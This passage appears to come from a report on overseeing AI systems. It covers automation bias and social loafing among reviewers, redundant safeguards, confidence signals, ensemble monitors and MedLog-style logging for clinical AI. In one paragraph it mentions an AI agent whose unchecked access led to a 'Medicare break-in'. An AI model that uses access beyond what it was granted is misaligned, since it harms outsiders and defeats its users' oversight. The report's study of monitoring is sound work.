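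A system monitor could easily be misled about how carefully participants checked the code. Participants did something beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 cases, so a dashboard that recorded whether they had checked the code would show 92%. Time would be a better sign, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. But part of that gap may be time spent repairing the defect after finding it.

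The study also suggests that visible failures make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This evidence is weak, because the second group had only six people and the overall fix rate was about the same before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%). If the result holds up, users of a system that seldom fails visibly will get few reminders to check it.

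Dissanayake and colleagues did not test how many of the same defects people would find in code written by a human, so the 43 unfixed defects can't all be attributed to automation bias. Some were hard to find, and the share that participants fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. All participants had the automated tests, and none had a second reviewer, so the experiment can't show whether either makes people check less.

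### Doctors who edit an AI's draft

Doctors can be careful about one kind of error and miss another in the same document. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a children's emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have discharge documents either assembled from a standard template or drafted by a language model for a doctor to edit. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

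The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported statements that the model had added (82%), but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly (27%). A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few errors of each kind. It may be because an invented statement doesn't match what the doctor remembers of the visit, whereas a wrong expansion appears where the doctor expects a medical term. For example, "RA" can mean "room air" or "rheumatoid arthritis".

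The errors did little measurable harm. None of the discrepancies in the 117 final medical records counted as seriously consequential, and families understood their instructions equally well in both groups. AI drafts can also improve doctors' notes. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six emergency physicians wrote notes for 50 test cases with and without an AI draft. Notes written with a draft were more complete and more correct, but the median writing time fell from 69.5 seconds to 32, which leaves little time to compare a draft with the patient's record.

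Doctors changed 83% of the drafts in the children's trial, which would look like diligent review to a monitor. Yesil recommends comparing the unedited drafts with the final records to find errors that persist. This would show which phrases survived, but the monitor would still need a clinician or the original notes to tell which were wrong. Counting could help in some cases. If the model often misread "RA" as rheumatoid arthritis, a list of how it expanded the abbreviation across patients would show the disease in an improbable number of toddlers, a pattern no single doctor would see.

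### Inspecting after a robot

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) reports the closest thing to a direct test of loafing with a machine. Forty-two students looked for scratches, cracks and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm had inspected each board first, and saw red marks where it had supposedly found a defect. The marks were correct for the first 240 pictures. In the last 80, five of the 24 defects had no mark.

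Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, missing 15%, while students working after the robot found 3.30, missing 34%. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, so the finding needs repeating with more people.

Both groups appeared to work equally hard. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that students moved with the mouse, which let the researchers record where they looked. Both groups uncovered about 90% of each picture and spent about the same time on it. Both said they had put in a lot of effort and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students with the robot kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, an organisation could not detect loafing by timing its reviewers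 or asking them how hard they tried.

The experiment cannot separate loafing from automation bias, because the robot was both a teammate and a machine that had been right for about an hour. Boredom could also explain the result, because the students in that group had gone through 240 pictures without an unmarked defect before the robot first missed one.

Even so, the robot and a student together would miss far fewer defects than either would alone. The robot missed 5.2% of all defects, and a student with no robot missed about 20%. If students missed 34% of the defects the robot missed and left its correct marks alone, about 1.8% of all defects would escape both. If they were as attentive as the students who worked alone, the figure would be 0.8%, so lower attention would more than double the number of defects that got through.

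Earlier experiments with pairs of people suggest the same. In one by Cymek and Manzey (2022), as summarised by Cymek and colleagues, two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no mistakes, the second checked less and less often, and missed more defects than people who did the job alone. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) studied people who cross-checked an automated process while doing other tasks, some alone and some with a partner, and Cymek and colleagues cite it as evidence that loafing can occur in a team of only two. In another experiment they describe, however, people who filled gift bags with cotton balls were no slower or less accurate with a human or robot partner than alone, though they tended to report the least effort when they worked with the robot.

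### Can a second checker make things worse?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra safeguards can increase the risks they are meant to reduce. His subject is the rush to add guards at US nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He describes three ways this could backfire:

- *Common-mode error*, where a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. In 1989 an engine on a DC-10 airliner exploded and the shrapnel cut all three of its hydraulic systems. Among guards, the cause might be one who is secretly helping the attackers.
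- *Social shirking*, which is Sagan's term for loafing. Each guard relies on the others.
- *Overcompensation*, where people take bigger risks because they feel protected. A hospital might, for example, start using an AI system on sicker patients because it now has a monitor.

Bunn's (2004) reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that guards affect each other's performance but shows how much the conclusion depends on the way shirking is calculated. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75% effective and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so six guards would all be completely ineffective. Bunn finds it more plausible that each extra guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, or perhaps 0.95. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming they succeed or fail independently.

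| Guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Adding a second guard, as an organisation does when it adds a monitor, helps under all three rules. The second guard would make things worse only if each guard dropped from 75% to below 50%. The robot experiment gives some idea of how likely that is. Two people who each catch 85% of defects should together catch 98%. If sharing the task lowered both to 66%, as it did for the students who followed the robot, they would together catch 88%, and the organisation would be paying a second salary to catch about three more defects in every hundred than one person would alone.

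Bunn says nobody knows the real shape of the curve, and that it may differ between sites and cultures. Extra people can also make each other more effective. Guards who would run from a fight they expect to lose may stand their ground as part of a larger force. A larger team can require two people to be present for any critical step, which protects against a dishonest insider such as the one alleged at Two Sigma.

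Common-mode error is a more serious threat to the case for a second overseer than shirking is. In *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008), a computer simulation of Sagan's ideas, common-mode errors made extra guards counterproductive, while shirking wasted effort and made those errors worse. A simulation can only show what its assumptions imply, but the result fits the table, where shirking alone does no harm at small numbers. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), a note that endorses Sagan's argument, also warns that an added check improves security only if it is truly independent.

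Two checkers are more likely to be independent if they use different information. The railway signalling experiment supports this, since students who read the code and students who ran it often missed different faults. But those students worked without partners, so the experiment did not test loafing. In the robot experiment, the student did have a partner, but both looked for the same defects on the same boards, so it did not test the effect of using different information. In the coding study, some participants asked the agent to check its own code. This check was not independent, because an agent that had misread a requirement could misread it again. None of these experiments tests overcompensation.

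### A decision-maker and a monitor are not doing the same check

Most of this research concerns two parties who inspect the same thing. A radiologist and a safety officer inspect different things, and it is unclear whether that makes loafing more or less likely. According to a summary by Cymek and colleagues, people loaf more when nobody can identify or evaluate their contribution, when the task seems unimportant, when a partner performs well and when their own work duplicates someone else's.

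The last condition favours split oversight, since the radiologist looks at scans and the officer at statistics. Overrides are also recorded with a name and a time, so the radiologist's contribution is partly visible. The other conditions are less favourable. A radiologist's decision to look twice at a scan that the AI called normal leaves no record if nothing turns up. The radiologist and the officer also don't see each other's misses, so each may overestimate how well the other is doing. However, working alongside others can also increase effort. People often do better at simple, well-practised tasks when others are present, and may compete if others can see who did what.

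The amount of loafing that would cancel a monitor's benefit depends on where the monitor gets its evidence. In the earlier example, a doctor who misses 30% of faults and a monitor with separate evidence who misses 40% should together miss 12%. If the doctor checks less carefully because the monitor exists, the doctor's miss rate would have to rise from 30% to 75% before the two missed as many faults as the doctor did alone. That is a large margin, but it is smaller if they tend to miss the same faults, which the covariance term measures.

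There is no such room if the monitor looks only at the doctor's overrides, because it then misses every fault the doctor misses. If the doctor's miss rate rises from 30% to 35% because the doctor feels backed up, five more faults in every hundred go unnoticed. The hospital would find more new faults without this monitor, or with one the doctors didn't know about.

An experiment could settle much of this by giving two groups of decision-makers the same planted errors and telling only one group that a technical team was watching the system. Bunn proposes a similar experiment for guards, using the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage, and wants outsiders to design the tests because guards are unlikely to believe that they shirk. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of errors caught from 70% to 60%, each group would need about 350 planted errors, and more if each person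 judged several. The robot experiment used far fewer, but a large hospital group could run one this large in a training system.

### Two overseers in a hiring process

The clearest example with both a decision-maker and a monitor is an exercise on paper. Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework by writing down who would oversee an AI system that scores recorded job interviews. The system transcribes what each applicant says and rates their fit for the job from 0 to 100%. Poor sound makes the transcript less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores.

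A hiring manager sees a warning about sound quality and transcription errors for each applicant, and can ignore the applicant's score. A technician sees how scores differ between groups of applicants, and can stop the system. Compliance officers judge whether the problems others report are about fairness, and can also stop the system. The instructions leave intervention to each person's discretion.

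Writing this down revealed a risk of *diffusion of responsibility*, where each person feels less obliged to act because somebody else could. Gaube and colleagues place the risk between two formally designated overseers but don't say which two. The manager and the technician are one likely pair. Suppose an applicant with a cheap microphone gets a garbled transcript and a score of 40%. The manager, with 200 more applicants to review, might assume that the technician would have stopped the system if it were treating people unfairly. The technician might see a slightly lower average for non-native speakers and assume that managers had already set the garbled transcripts aside.

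The exercise does not show how often this happens, since nobody measured how anyone behaved. The problem arose because the roles left open who had to act and on what evidence, not just because there were two of them. Merging them would remove the ambiguity, but one person would then have to do both kinds of checking. Gaube and colleagues instead call for clearer roles and ways of holding people to account. In this example, the manager could be required to report every transcript above a set error rate, and the technician to compare the number of reports with the number of bad transcripts in the logs. The technician would then notice within weeks if the manager had stopped reporting them.

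## What an AI should tell the decision-maker

A warning about a garbled transcript is useful to a hiring manager because it can lead them to ignore the score, listen to the recording or ask for a second interview. The usefulness of anything else an AI system might report to a decision-maker also depends on whether it would change what that person does in the case at hand.

Suppose a radiologist would read an unflagged scan a second time if the chance of a missed bleed were above 5%. An accurate message that raises the estimated chance from 1% to 2% wouldn't change that decision, but one that raises it to 10% would lead the radiologist to reread the scan. The tool's overall error rate usually doesn't change the decision because it is the same for every patient.

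### What to include

| Message | What the decision-maker might do | How the message can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in this output | Look again at doubtful outputs | The figure is right on average but wrong for this kind of case |
| Missing or out-of-date inputs | Order a test, find the current value or ignore the score | Most cases lack something, so the message is always there |
| A case unlike the training data | Judge the case unaided | The check reacts to harmless oddities and misses important ones |
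| A recent change of version | Check the outputs that the change could affect | "Various improvements" gives nobody anything to check |
| A known weakness that applies here | Look for that particular error | The same disclaimer appears on every case |
| The system did not run | Do the work the system would have done | A system that has crashed cannot report it |

The system can limit messages about missing inputs by reporting only those that could affect the decision. At Pennsylvania, the model prompted oncologists if a patient's predicted risk of death was above 10%. If a patient without recent blood tests scores 9%, and plausible results would put the score anywhere from 4% to 25%, the system should tell the oncologist. If plausible results would leave the score below 3%, it can omit the message. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) distinguishes two responses to such a gap: asking for more information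 about the patient and passing the case to a clinician. A system should never fill the gap with a placeholder that looks like data, such as the −1 that Citigroup's software used for a missing price.

Simple rules can catch many cases outside a system's scope. For example, software that does not cover children can check the patient's age. Statistical checks can catch unusual images that nobody wrote a rule for, but the system may still read an unusual image correctly.

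Decision-makers may not discover a system's weaknesses through experience. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. Telling people about errors can help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 175 students acted as clinicians and classified tissue samples, and a warning reduced the bias they picked up from the AI. A specific warning, such as "this tool often misses small bleeds on scans from this machine", also gives a radiologist something to look for.

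The results screen should show "no AI result" by default and change only when a result arrives. Then, if the software crashes, the radiologist can distinguish unprocessed scans from those classified as normal.

An AI agent's user needs to know what the agent did, what it did not check and which permissions it used. In the coding experiment, listing each written requirement with the test that covers it would have shown that no test covered refunds. A list of the systems an agent entered and the access it used could have exposed the Medicare break-in to whoever set the task. Software outside the agent's control should compile that list from logs and put irreversible actions and actions affecting outsiders at the top. These proposals are based on past failures, not on experiments with users.

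### A score that is right on average

A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches how often outputs with that score are right. In one example, a tool gives 1,000 outputs a confidence score of 90%, and 900 are right. The score is perfectly calibrated overall but badly wrong for one scanner.

| Scans from | Outputs with 90% confidence | Right | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older scanners | 900 | 846 | 94% |
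| New scanner | 100 | 54 | 54% |
| All scanners | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

A radiologist reading scans from the new scanner expects ten errors in 100 outputs and gets 46. Calibrating the score separately for each scanner would fix this, but only if there are enough cases with known outcomes. With 100 scans, the estimate that 54% of outputs are correct has a standard error of about five percentage points. With ten scans, the standard error would be about 16 points, and the tool should then report that it has too few cases from this scanner to give a figure.

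Calibration alone does not make a score useful. If a tool is right 90% of the time and gives every output 90% confidence, its score is calibrated but does not help anyone choose which outputs to check.

### Five models that check a sixth

Some commercial tools give no confidence score. Fang and colleagues at Stanford developed the *Ensemble Monitoring Model* to produce one for a brain-bleed detector that answers only yes or no. They trained five neural networks of different designs to do the same job, using 18,370 scans from a public dataset. All five process each new scan, and the share that agree with the commercial tool is the confidence signal. The method requires no access to the tool's inner workings and no later diagnosis.

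If the tool reports a bleed, the radiologist should have more confidence than usual when all five networks agree with it, about the same when three or four do, and less when two or fewer do. If the tool reports no bleed, the radiologist should have less confidence only when all five networks disagree with it.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on 2,919 scans, of which 1,315 showed a bleed.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Share wrong |
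|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with the tool | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

The signal separates reliable outputs from doubtful ones fairly well. But 138 of the tool's 592 errors, nearly a quarter, came with unanimous agreement, and a radiologist would see those scans marked for increased confidence. The published counts imply that 117 of the 138 errors were bleeds that the tool and all five networks missed. Most of the 138 scans had very subtle bleeds or features that closely resembled a bleed. The tool and the networks therefore have the same covariance problem as two human overseers, in that they tend to fail on the same cases.

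The value of a low-confidence warning also depends on how common bleeds are. The next table shows the relative gain in accuracy from reviewing low-confidence outputs and the rate of false alarms, which are reviews of outputs that were already right.

| Scans with a bleed | Tool reports a bleed: gain | False alarms | Tool reports no bleed: gain | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
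| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

When bleeds are rare, questioning the tool's positive results is useful because a larger share of them are wrong, but questioning its negative results mostly wastes time because nearly all of them are right. However, this comparison assumes a missed bleed is no worse than an unnecessary review, and a hospital might accept several extra reviews to find one more bleed.

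The gains also depend on the assumption that radiologists always reach the right answer when they review a low-confidence output. The evaluation did not test this assumption with radiologists using the signal. The team's later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), adds that performance differed between gender, age and racial groups, probably because of gaps in the training data. The confidence signal, like an ordinary confidence score, can therefore be misleading for a subgroup.

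### Do people reject more wrong outputs?

In most recent experiments, extra information changed how often people followed an AI's advice but did not make them better at rejecting wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. The AI system's overall advice was right 75% of the time, and some participants also saw its separate assessments of the car's photographs and specifications.

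When the two assessments agreed, people who saw them rejected 25% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% for people who saw only the overall advice. When the assessments disagreed, seeing them made almost no difference (46.7% against 46.2%). The researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not predict accuracy. In the Ensemble Monitoring Model it does, so some extra trust is justified. But if radiologists react as these car buyers did, they will check the advice less carefully when the networks agree and no more carefully when the networks disagree, which is when they should take a second look.

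Written explanations in the same experiment raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice did not change significantly (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them). People made more correct decisions overall, but only because they more often followed an AI that was usually right.

More detail about uncertainty did not improve accuracy in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026). The study gave 192 people difficult medical questions along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants saw either no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or highlighting on uncertain words. Accuracy was 66% with no uncertainty information and between 62% and 65% with the other displays, a difference that could be due to chance. Highlighting increased agreement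 with the model from 67% to 73%. The diagram made people less likely to check elsewhere, with the model's links opened for 32% of questions instead of 56%. The model's uncertainty scores may have been part of the problem, since language models are often confident when they are wrong.

Citations can be persuasive in the same way. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the AI, and in only eight of 23 where they thought one did. These numbers are small. The physicians also rated the citations themselves, so a plausible wrong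 answer might have caused both the good rating and the change of mind.

Other, weaker results suggest the same. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that the type of explanation affected neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the AI. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw uncertainty scores and still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Users' opinions of a display are a poor substitute for testing its effect on their decisions. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025), 42 nurses rated calibrated uncertainty ranges as clear and useful, but the survey did not measure their decisions.

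Many of these participants were not specialists, and specialists may be harder to mislead. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin diagnosis in which AI explanations misled laypeople more than experienced physicians. But *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites studies in which confidence scores improved medical diagnosis, and in which explanations helped because they showed where the AI might fail.

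Whether a confidence score helps depends partly on whether the person can do better than the AI on cases where the AI has low confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people followed confident recommendations more than unconfident ones but made no better decisions, because they also struggled with the low-confidence cases. A message that points to evidence may be more useful than a number such as "Confidence 72%". For example, "This bright area could be calcification, which the tool often mistakes for blood" gives a radiologist something to check on the scan.

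### When the system withholds its advice

One option is to hide doubtful outputs that might mislead people. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) argues that a medical AI should make recommendations only when it is sufficiently confident, because clinicians have to verify each one. Offering an answer can also discourage doubt. In five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice almost stopped choosing that response, even though the advice was usually wrong.

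But hiding advice has its own effects. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat hypothetical patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, a combination of these or none. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other, the system hid the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers the conditions for which the system would hide its prediction.

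| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions hidden | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have taken a hidden prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, or concentrated on the conditions for which they saw a prediction. Better wording might not be enough, because the clinicians had already confirmed that a deferral did not mean the AI had ruled the condition out. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools at work but by only 2 points among those who had. Practice with them might therefore help, though the experienced group also differed in age and profession.

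Withholding advice can also affect how people treat later advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people a series of financial decisions. For some participants, the AI twice displayed "No advice available". Among people who rated their financial skills highly, this raised acceptance of later advice from 38.2% to 53.3%, perhaps because they welcomed having less advice to evaluate. Among those who rated their skills lower, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, which could be due to chance. All the advice was sound, so the experiment does not show whether withholding advice helps people reject bad advice.

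### When should a message interrupt?

Decision-makers may ignore these messages if they get too many. If six kinds of message each apply to only 5% of cases, independently of each other, about 26% of cases will have at least one. Citigroup's trader and clinicians at the Mayo Clinic readily dismissed warnings that arrived in large numbers.

Leaving out messages that would not change the decision removes much of this load. The rest need not all interrupt.

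| Form | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupting message | A serious error is likely and action cannot wait | People learn to dismiss it |
| Passive display beside the output | The person is about to judge the case anyway | People overlook it |
| Silence | The message would not change the decision | People take it as reassurance |

A message earns an interruption if the person can act on it now and the expected benefit exceeds the cost:

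chance that the output is wrong × extra chance of catching the error by interrupting × harm avoided > cost of interrupting

Suppose an interruption takes one minute of a radiologist's time, and the hospital would give up 60 minutes of radiologists' time to prevent one error of this kind. If interrupting makes the radiologist 50 percentage points more likely to catch the error than a passive display would, an interruption is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above one in 30. But at that threshold, up to 29 of every 30 interruptions could be false alarms, and radiologists would soon start dismissing them. If the extra chance of catching the error falls to five percentage points, the chance of an error has to exceed one in three. A hospital should therefore measure how radiologists respond to interruptions and raise the threshold if they stop paying attention to them. The experiments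 described above did not compare interruptions with passive displays, so this rule still needs testing.

By this rule, if a radiologist is already reading a scan, a low-confidence warning can usually appear beside the AI's result. The software did not process the child's scan, and a note attached to it could go unread while the scan waits in the queue. The message should therefore interrupt the radiographer, who can ask for an urgent reading.

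The timing of the AI's advice also matters. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who made their own judgement first were sceptical of AI advice that contradicted it. They were more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted correct advice. Showing the AI's output second may therefore protect a correct first judgement, but people may also miss some useful corrections. It also takes longer, so it is poorly suited to urgent warnings.

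The best time for an agent to interrupt the user is before an action that nobody can undo or that needs access the user has not granted. For example, an agent researching medical spending can wait until its final report to list the public pages it read. But before it uses a login or gets around a restriction, it should ask the user and wait for an answer.

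## What an AI should send to the system monitor

Because the system monitor looks for patterns across many outputs and for their causes, information is useful if it helps the monitor group cases, compare the groups or rule out an explanation. A confidence score of 55% on one scan might prompt a radiologist to look again. The monitor can do little with that score, but could learn a lot from a year of scores sorted by scanner.

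### A record of every output

*A global log for medical AI* proposes MedLog, a standard record format. Each time software calls a model, MedLog creates a record with nine fields: a header with the time and server, the model's version, the user, the patient, the inputs, internal artefacts such as reasoning traces, the outputs, the outcomes and any feedback. The table adapts these fields to split oversight.

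| Field | What to record | What the monitor can find with it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The values the model used, with their units and the time of each measurement | Missing, outdated or wrongly scaled data |
| Version | The model, its settings, and any drug or code lists it relies on | Faults that began with an update |
| Output | Every score or text, including scores too low to trigger an alert | Alerts that should have fired |
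| Recipient | The person or role, and the screen or inbox | Warnings that go to someone who can't act on them |
| Seen | Whether and when the output appeared on somebody's screen | Alerts that nobody had a chance to answer |
| Action | What the person did over the next hours or days | Apparent acceptances that the person later reversed |
| Override reason | A choice from a short menu, with room for comments | Correct alerts that come too early or go to the wrong person |
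| Later outcome | What happened, how anyone knows, and any treatment in between | Wrong outputs, and correct ones that treatment made look wrong |
| Local context | Site, department, device and laboratory | Faults confined to one place or supplier |

An alert may fire without ever reaching a screen. Al Wahsh and colleagues counted about 51 million alert events in six months at the Mayo Clinic's hospitals, and 92.7% came from alerts that were passive or never displayed. If the log doesn't separate these from alerts that interrupted someone, the monitor can't tell whether a nurse who didn't respond ignored the alert or never saw it. Even an alert on the screen may go unread, as Citigroup's list of 711 warnings did.

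Software can fill in most of the fields, but only the decision-maker can give the reason for an override. The menu of reasons needs to include some other than error. In one British test of monitoring software, described below, readers who rejected an AI's output could choose "input data incorrect", "results incorrect" or "result poor quality". None of these fits a finding that is correct but irrelevant to the patient.

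The log should also cover outputs that did not lead to an alert. A MedLog pilot in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, recorded a prediction for every patient every five minutes. In another pilot, in Ho Chi Minh City, a model used signals from a wearable sensor to predict worsening tetanus, and the software created a record only when the predicted probability passed 50%. The Ho Chi Minh City log could show which alerts were wrong, but on its own it could not show what the model had predicted for patients who worsened without an alert.

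MedLog builds each record from a series of messages. The first arrives when the model starts work, and later ones add the output, the outcome and any feedback. If the model crashes halfway, an unfinished record remains, so the monitor can count failures that would otherwise go unrecorded. If nothing calls the model, no record is created, and the monitor can find the missed case only by comparing the log with an independent list, such as the scanner's list of the patients it scanned.

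### Early alarms and old blood tests in Bern

The Bern pilot tested MedLog on BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. The pilot produced 223,840 records over 114 days, covering 212 patients in a trial of the model.

Clinicians complained that BEACON often sounded alarms just after a patient arrived. In the log, 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour after admission. At one record every five minutes, the average patient had about 88 hours of monitoring, so the first hour was only about 1% of the monitored time. The share was similar for patients who later developed organ failure (16.4%) and those who stayed stable (17.4%), which suggests that the early alarms did little to predict who would deteriorate. Doctors are also usually at the bedside in that hour. The team therefore stopped sending them BEACON's alarms during the first hour.

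Neither side could easily have justified this change alone. The clinicians knew that the alarms were a nuisance but not whether they predicted anything. The monitor had the alarms on file but, without the complaint, had no particular reason to sort them by hours since admission. The new policy deliberately withholds some alarms, so the log should keep recording them. If some of the withheld alarms turn out to be for patients who deteriorate early, the monitor can reconsider the policy.

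The log also showed a problem the clinicians had not noticed. BEACON uses laboratory results such as lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when circulation is failing. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 if their last lactate test was less than two hours old and 0.01 if it was more than 22 hours old. The model had partly learned to treat a recent test as a sign that doctors were worried. A doctor who saw the score fall might think the patient was improving when the data were just getting old.

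Some of that fall may be justified, because doctors probably order fewer tests for patients who look well, and some of those patients may have deteriorated suddenly. The model's developers had looked for this effect before deployment and found only a small one, but their analysis excluded times when lactate or blood pressure measurements were missing, which is when the problem is worst. Detecting it after deployment required linking each prediction to the age of each input and the patient's later outcome.

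The model may also influence the testing it depends on. Patients had a lactate test within four hours of 74% of alarms, compared with 60% for similar periods without an alarm. The alarms may have prompted some of these tests, or doctors may have noticed on their own the same deterioration that triggered the alarms. If the alarms do prompt tests, a patient who gets no alarm may also get fewer tests, which would keep the score low.

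### Automatic checks and their false alarms

Nobody can read 223,840 records, so the monitor also needs automatic checks. Ordinary software monitoring is not enough, because a system can stay available and return valid-looking answers while its predictions get worse (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*). Its processor and memory use can also look normal throughout (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*).

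| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Common false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liveness signal | A crash or lost connection | A rule that runs but never fires | Lost messages, planned maintenance |
| Expected volume | An alert that stops or surges | A slow decline; models that always flag the same number | Weekends, seasons, a new clinic |
| Subgroup statistics | A fault at one site or in one group of patients | Groups that the log does not identify | Chance differences in small groups |
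| Drift alarm on inputs | New units, test kits or scanner settings | A change in outcomes when the inputs look the same | Real changes that don't affect decisions |
| Live test case | A break anywhere between input and screen | Faults that affect only other kinds of case | Intended changes that nobody added to the test |

There is little evidence on how well such checks work in practice. Naveed and colleagues found that, of 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation and only nine had evaluated it in live use.

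**Liveness signals.** A crashed system can't report its own failure, so the receiving software has to raise an alarm when an expected message doesn't arrive. If a system sends a message every minute and one in 1,000 gets lost, an alarm triggered by a single missing message will go off falsely about ten times a week. Waiting for three missing messages in a row almost eliminates these false alarms, if losses are independent, and delays a real alarm by only two minutes.

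A signal that includes counts is more informative than "running" and takes no more effort to send. In the Royal College of Radiologists' example, a message such as "40 scans received, 38 processed, two skipped because the patient was under 18" would have revealed that the child's scan was skipped.

An **expected volume** check compares each alert's count with its usual level. It would have caught the failure of the lead-testing alert in Boston within a day or so, because about 208 firings a day disappeared at once. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* describes such a check for a shingles vaccination alert. If the daily volume is unusual, staff can search the alert log and patient records for the cause. The team left weekends out of its chart of acceptance rates because so few alerts fired then that the rates varied widely.

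The right comparison depends on how fast the fault develops. In the simple model of Boston's thyroid alert, firings fell by about 30 each month from a normal level of about 840, and the monthly total would vary by about 29 by chance alone. Comparing each month with the previous one would probably never have raised an alarm. Comparing each month with a fixed level from before the decline would have shown a clear shortfall within about four months. The fault was instead found by accident, after two years or more. But a fixed level becomes outdated as a hospital grows.

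Boston had 201 active alerts. If the monitor checked each one daily and investigated any count more than three standard deviations from normal, chance would produce about four false alarms a week. Repeat firings for the same patient make real counts vary more than this calculation assumes. More sophisticated statistical methods may help. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* cites a comparison in which six methods all detected known malfunctions in four clinical decision support systems. But a method must also avoid false alarms, since one that raised an alarm every day would detect the same malfunctions.

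**Subgroup statistics** reveal faults that the overall error rate hides, like the laboratory's change of units. A real example comes from MedLog's largest pilot, at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, where a model predicts which patients will miss an appointment. The model predicted that 31.7% of patients would miss evening appointments, but 58.5% did. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of 2.9 million predictions, so this error changed the overall average by about 0.02 percentage points. The log also recorded the department, which suggested a cause. Women's health accounted for 42.2% of evening appointments but only 5.9% of the rest, so the model had seen few patients like these.

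Small groups also produce false alarms. In Bern, the monitor compared BEACON's performance for men and women in successive 18-day periods. The gap briefly passed the alarm threshold in early February 2026. The paper attributes the spike to small numbers, which is plausible because only 64 of the 212 patients were women, about ten per period. The threshold was also unreliable, since it relied on a standard deviation estimated from just two periods. There may still be a lasting difference, because over the whole pilot BEACON was less accurate for women at predicting circulatory failure (AUROC of 0.81, against 0.87 for men).

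In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested drift alarms on old chest X-rays from two health organisations in England and Scotland, using two commercial AI tools. For each finding a tool could report, they used one chart to detect a rise in positive results and another to detect a fall. They set each chart to have about a 5% chance of a false alarm, without adjusting for the number of charts. Four charts raised alarms. If the tools covered 40 findings between them, there would be 80 charts, and about four alarms would be expected by chance.

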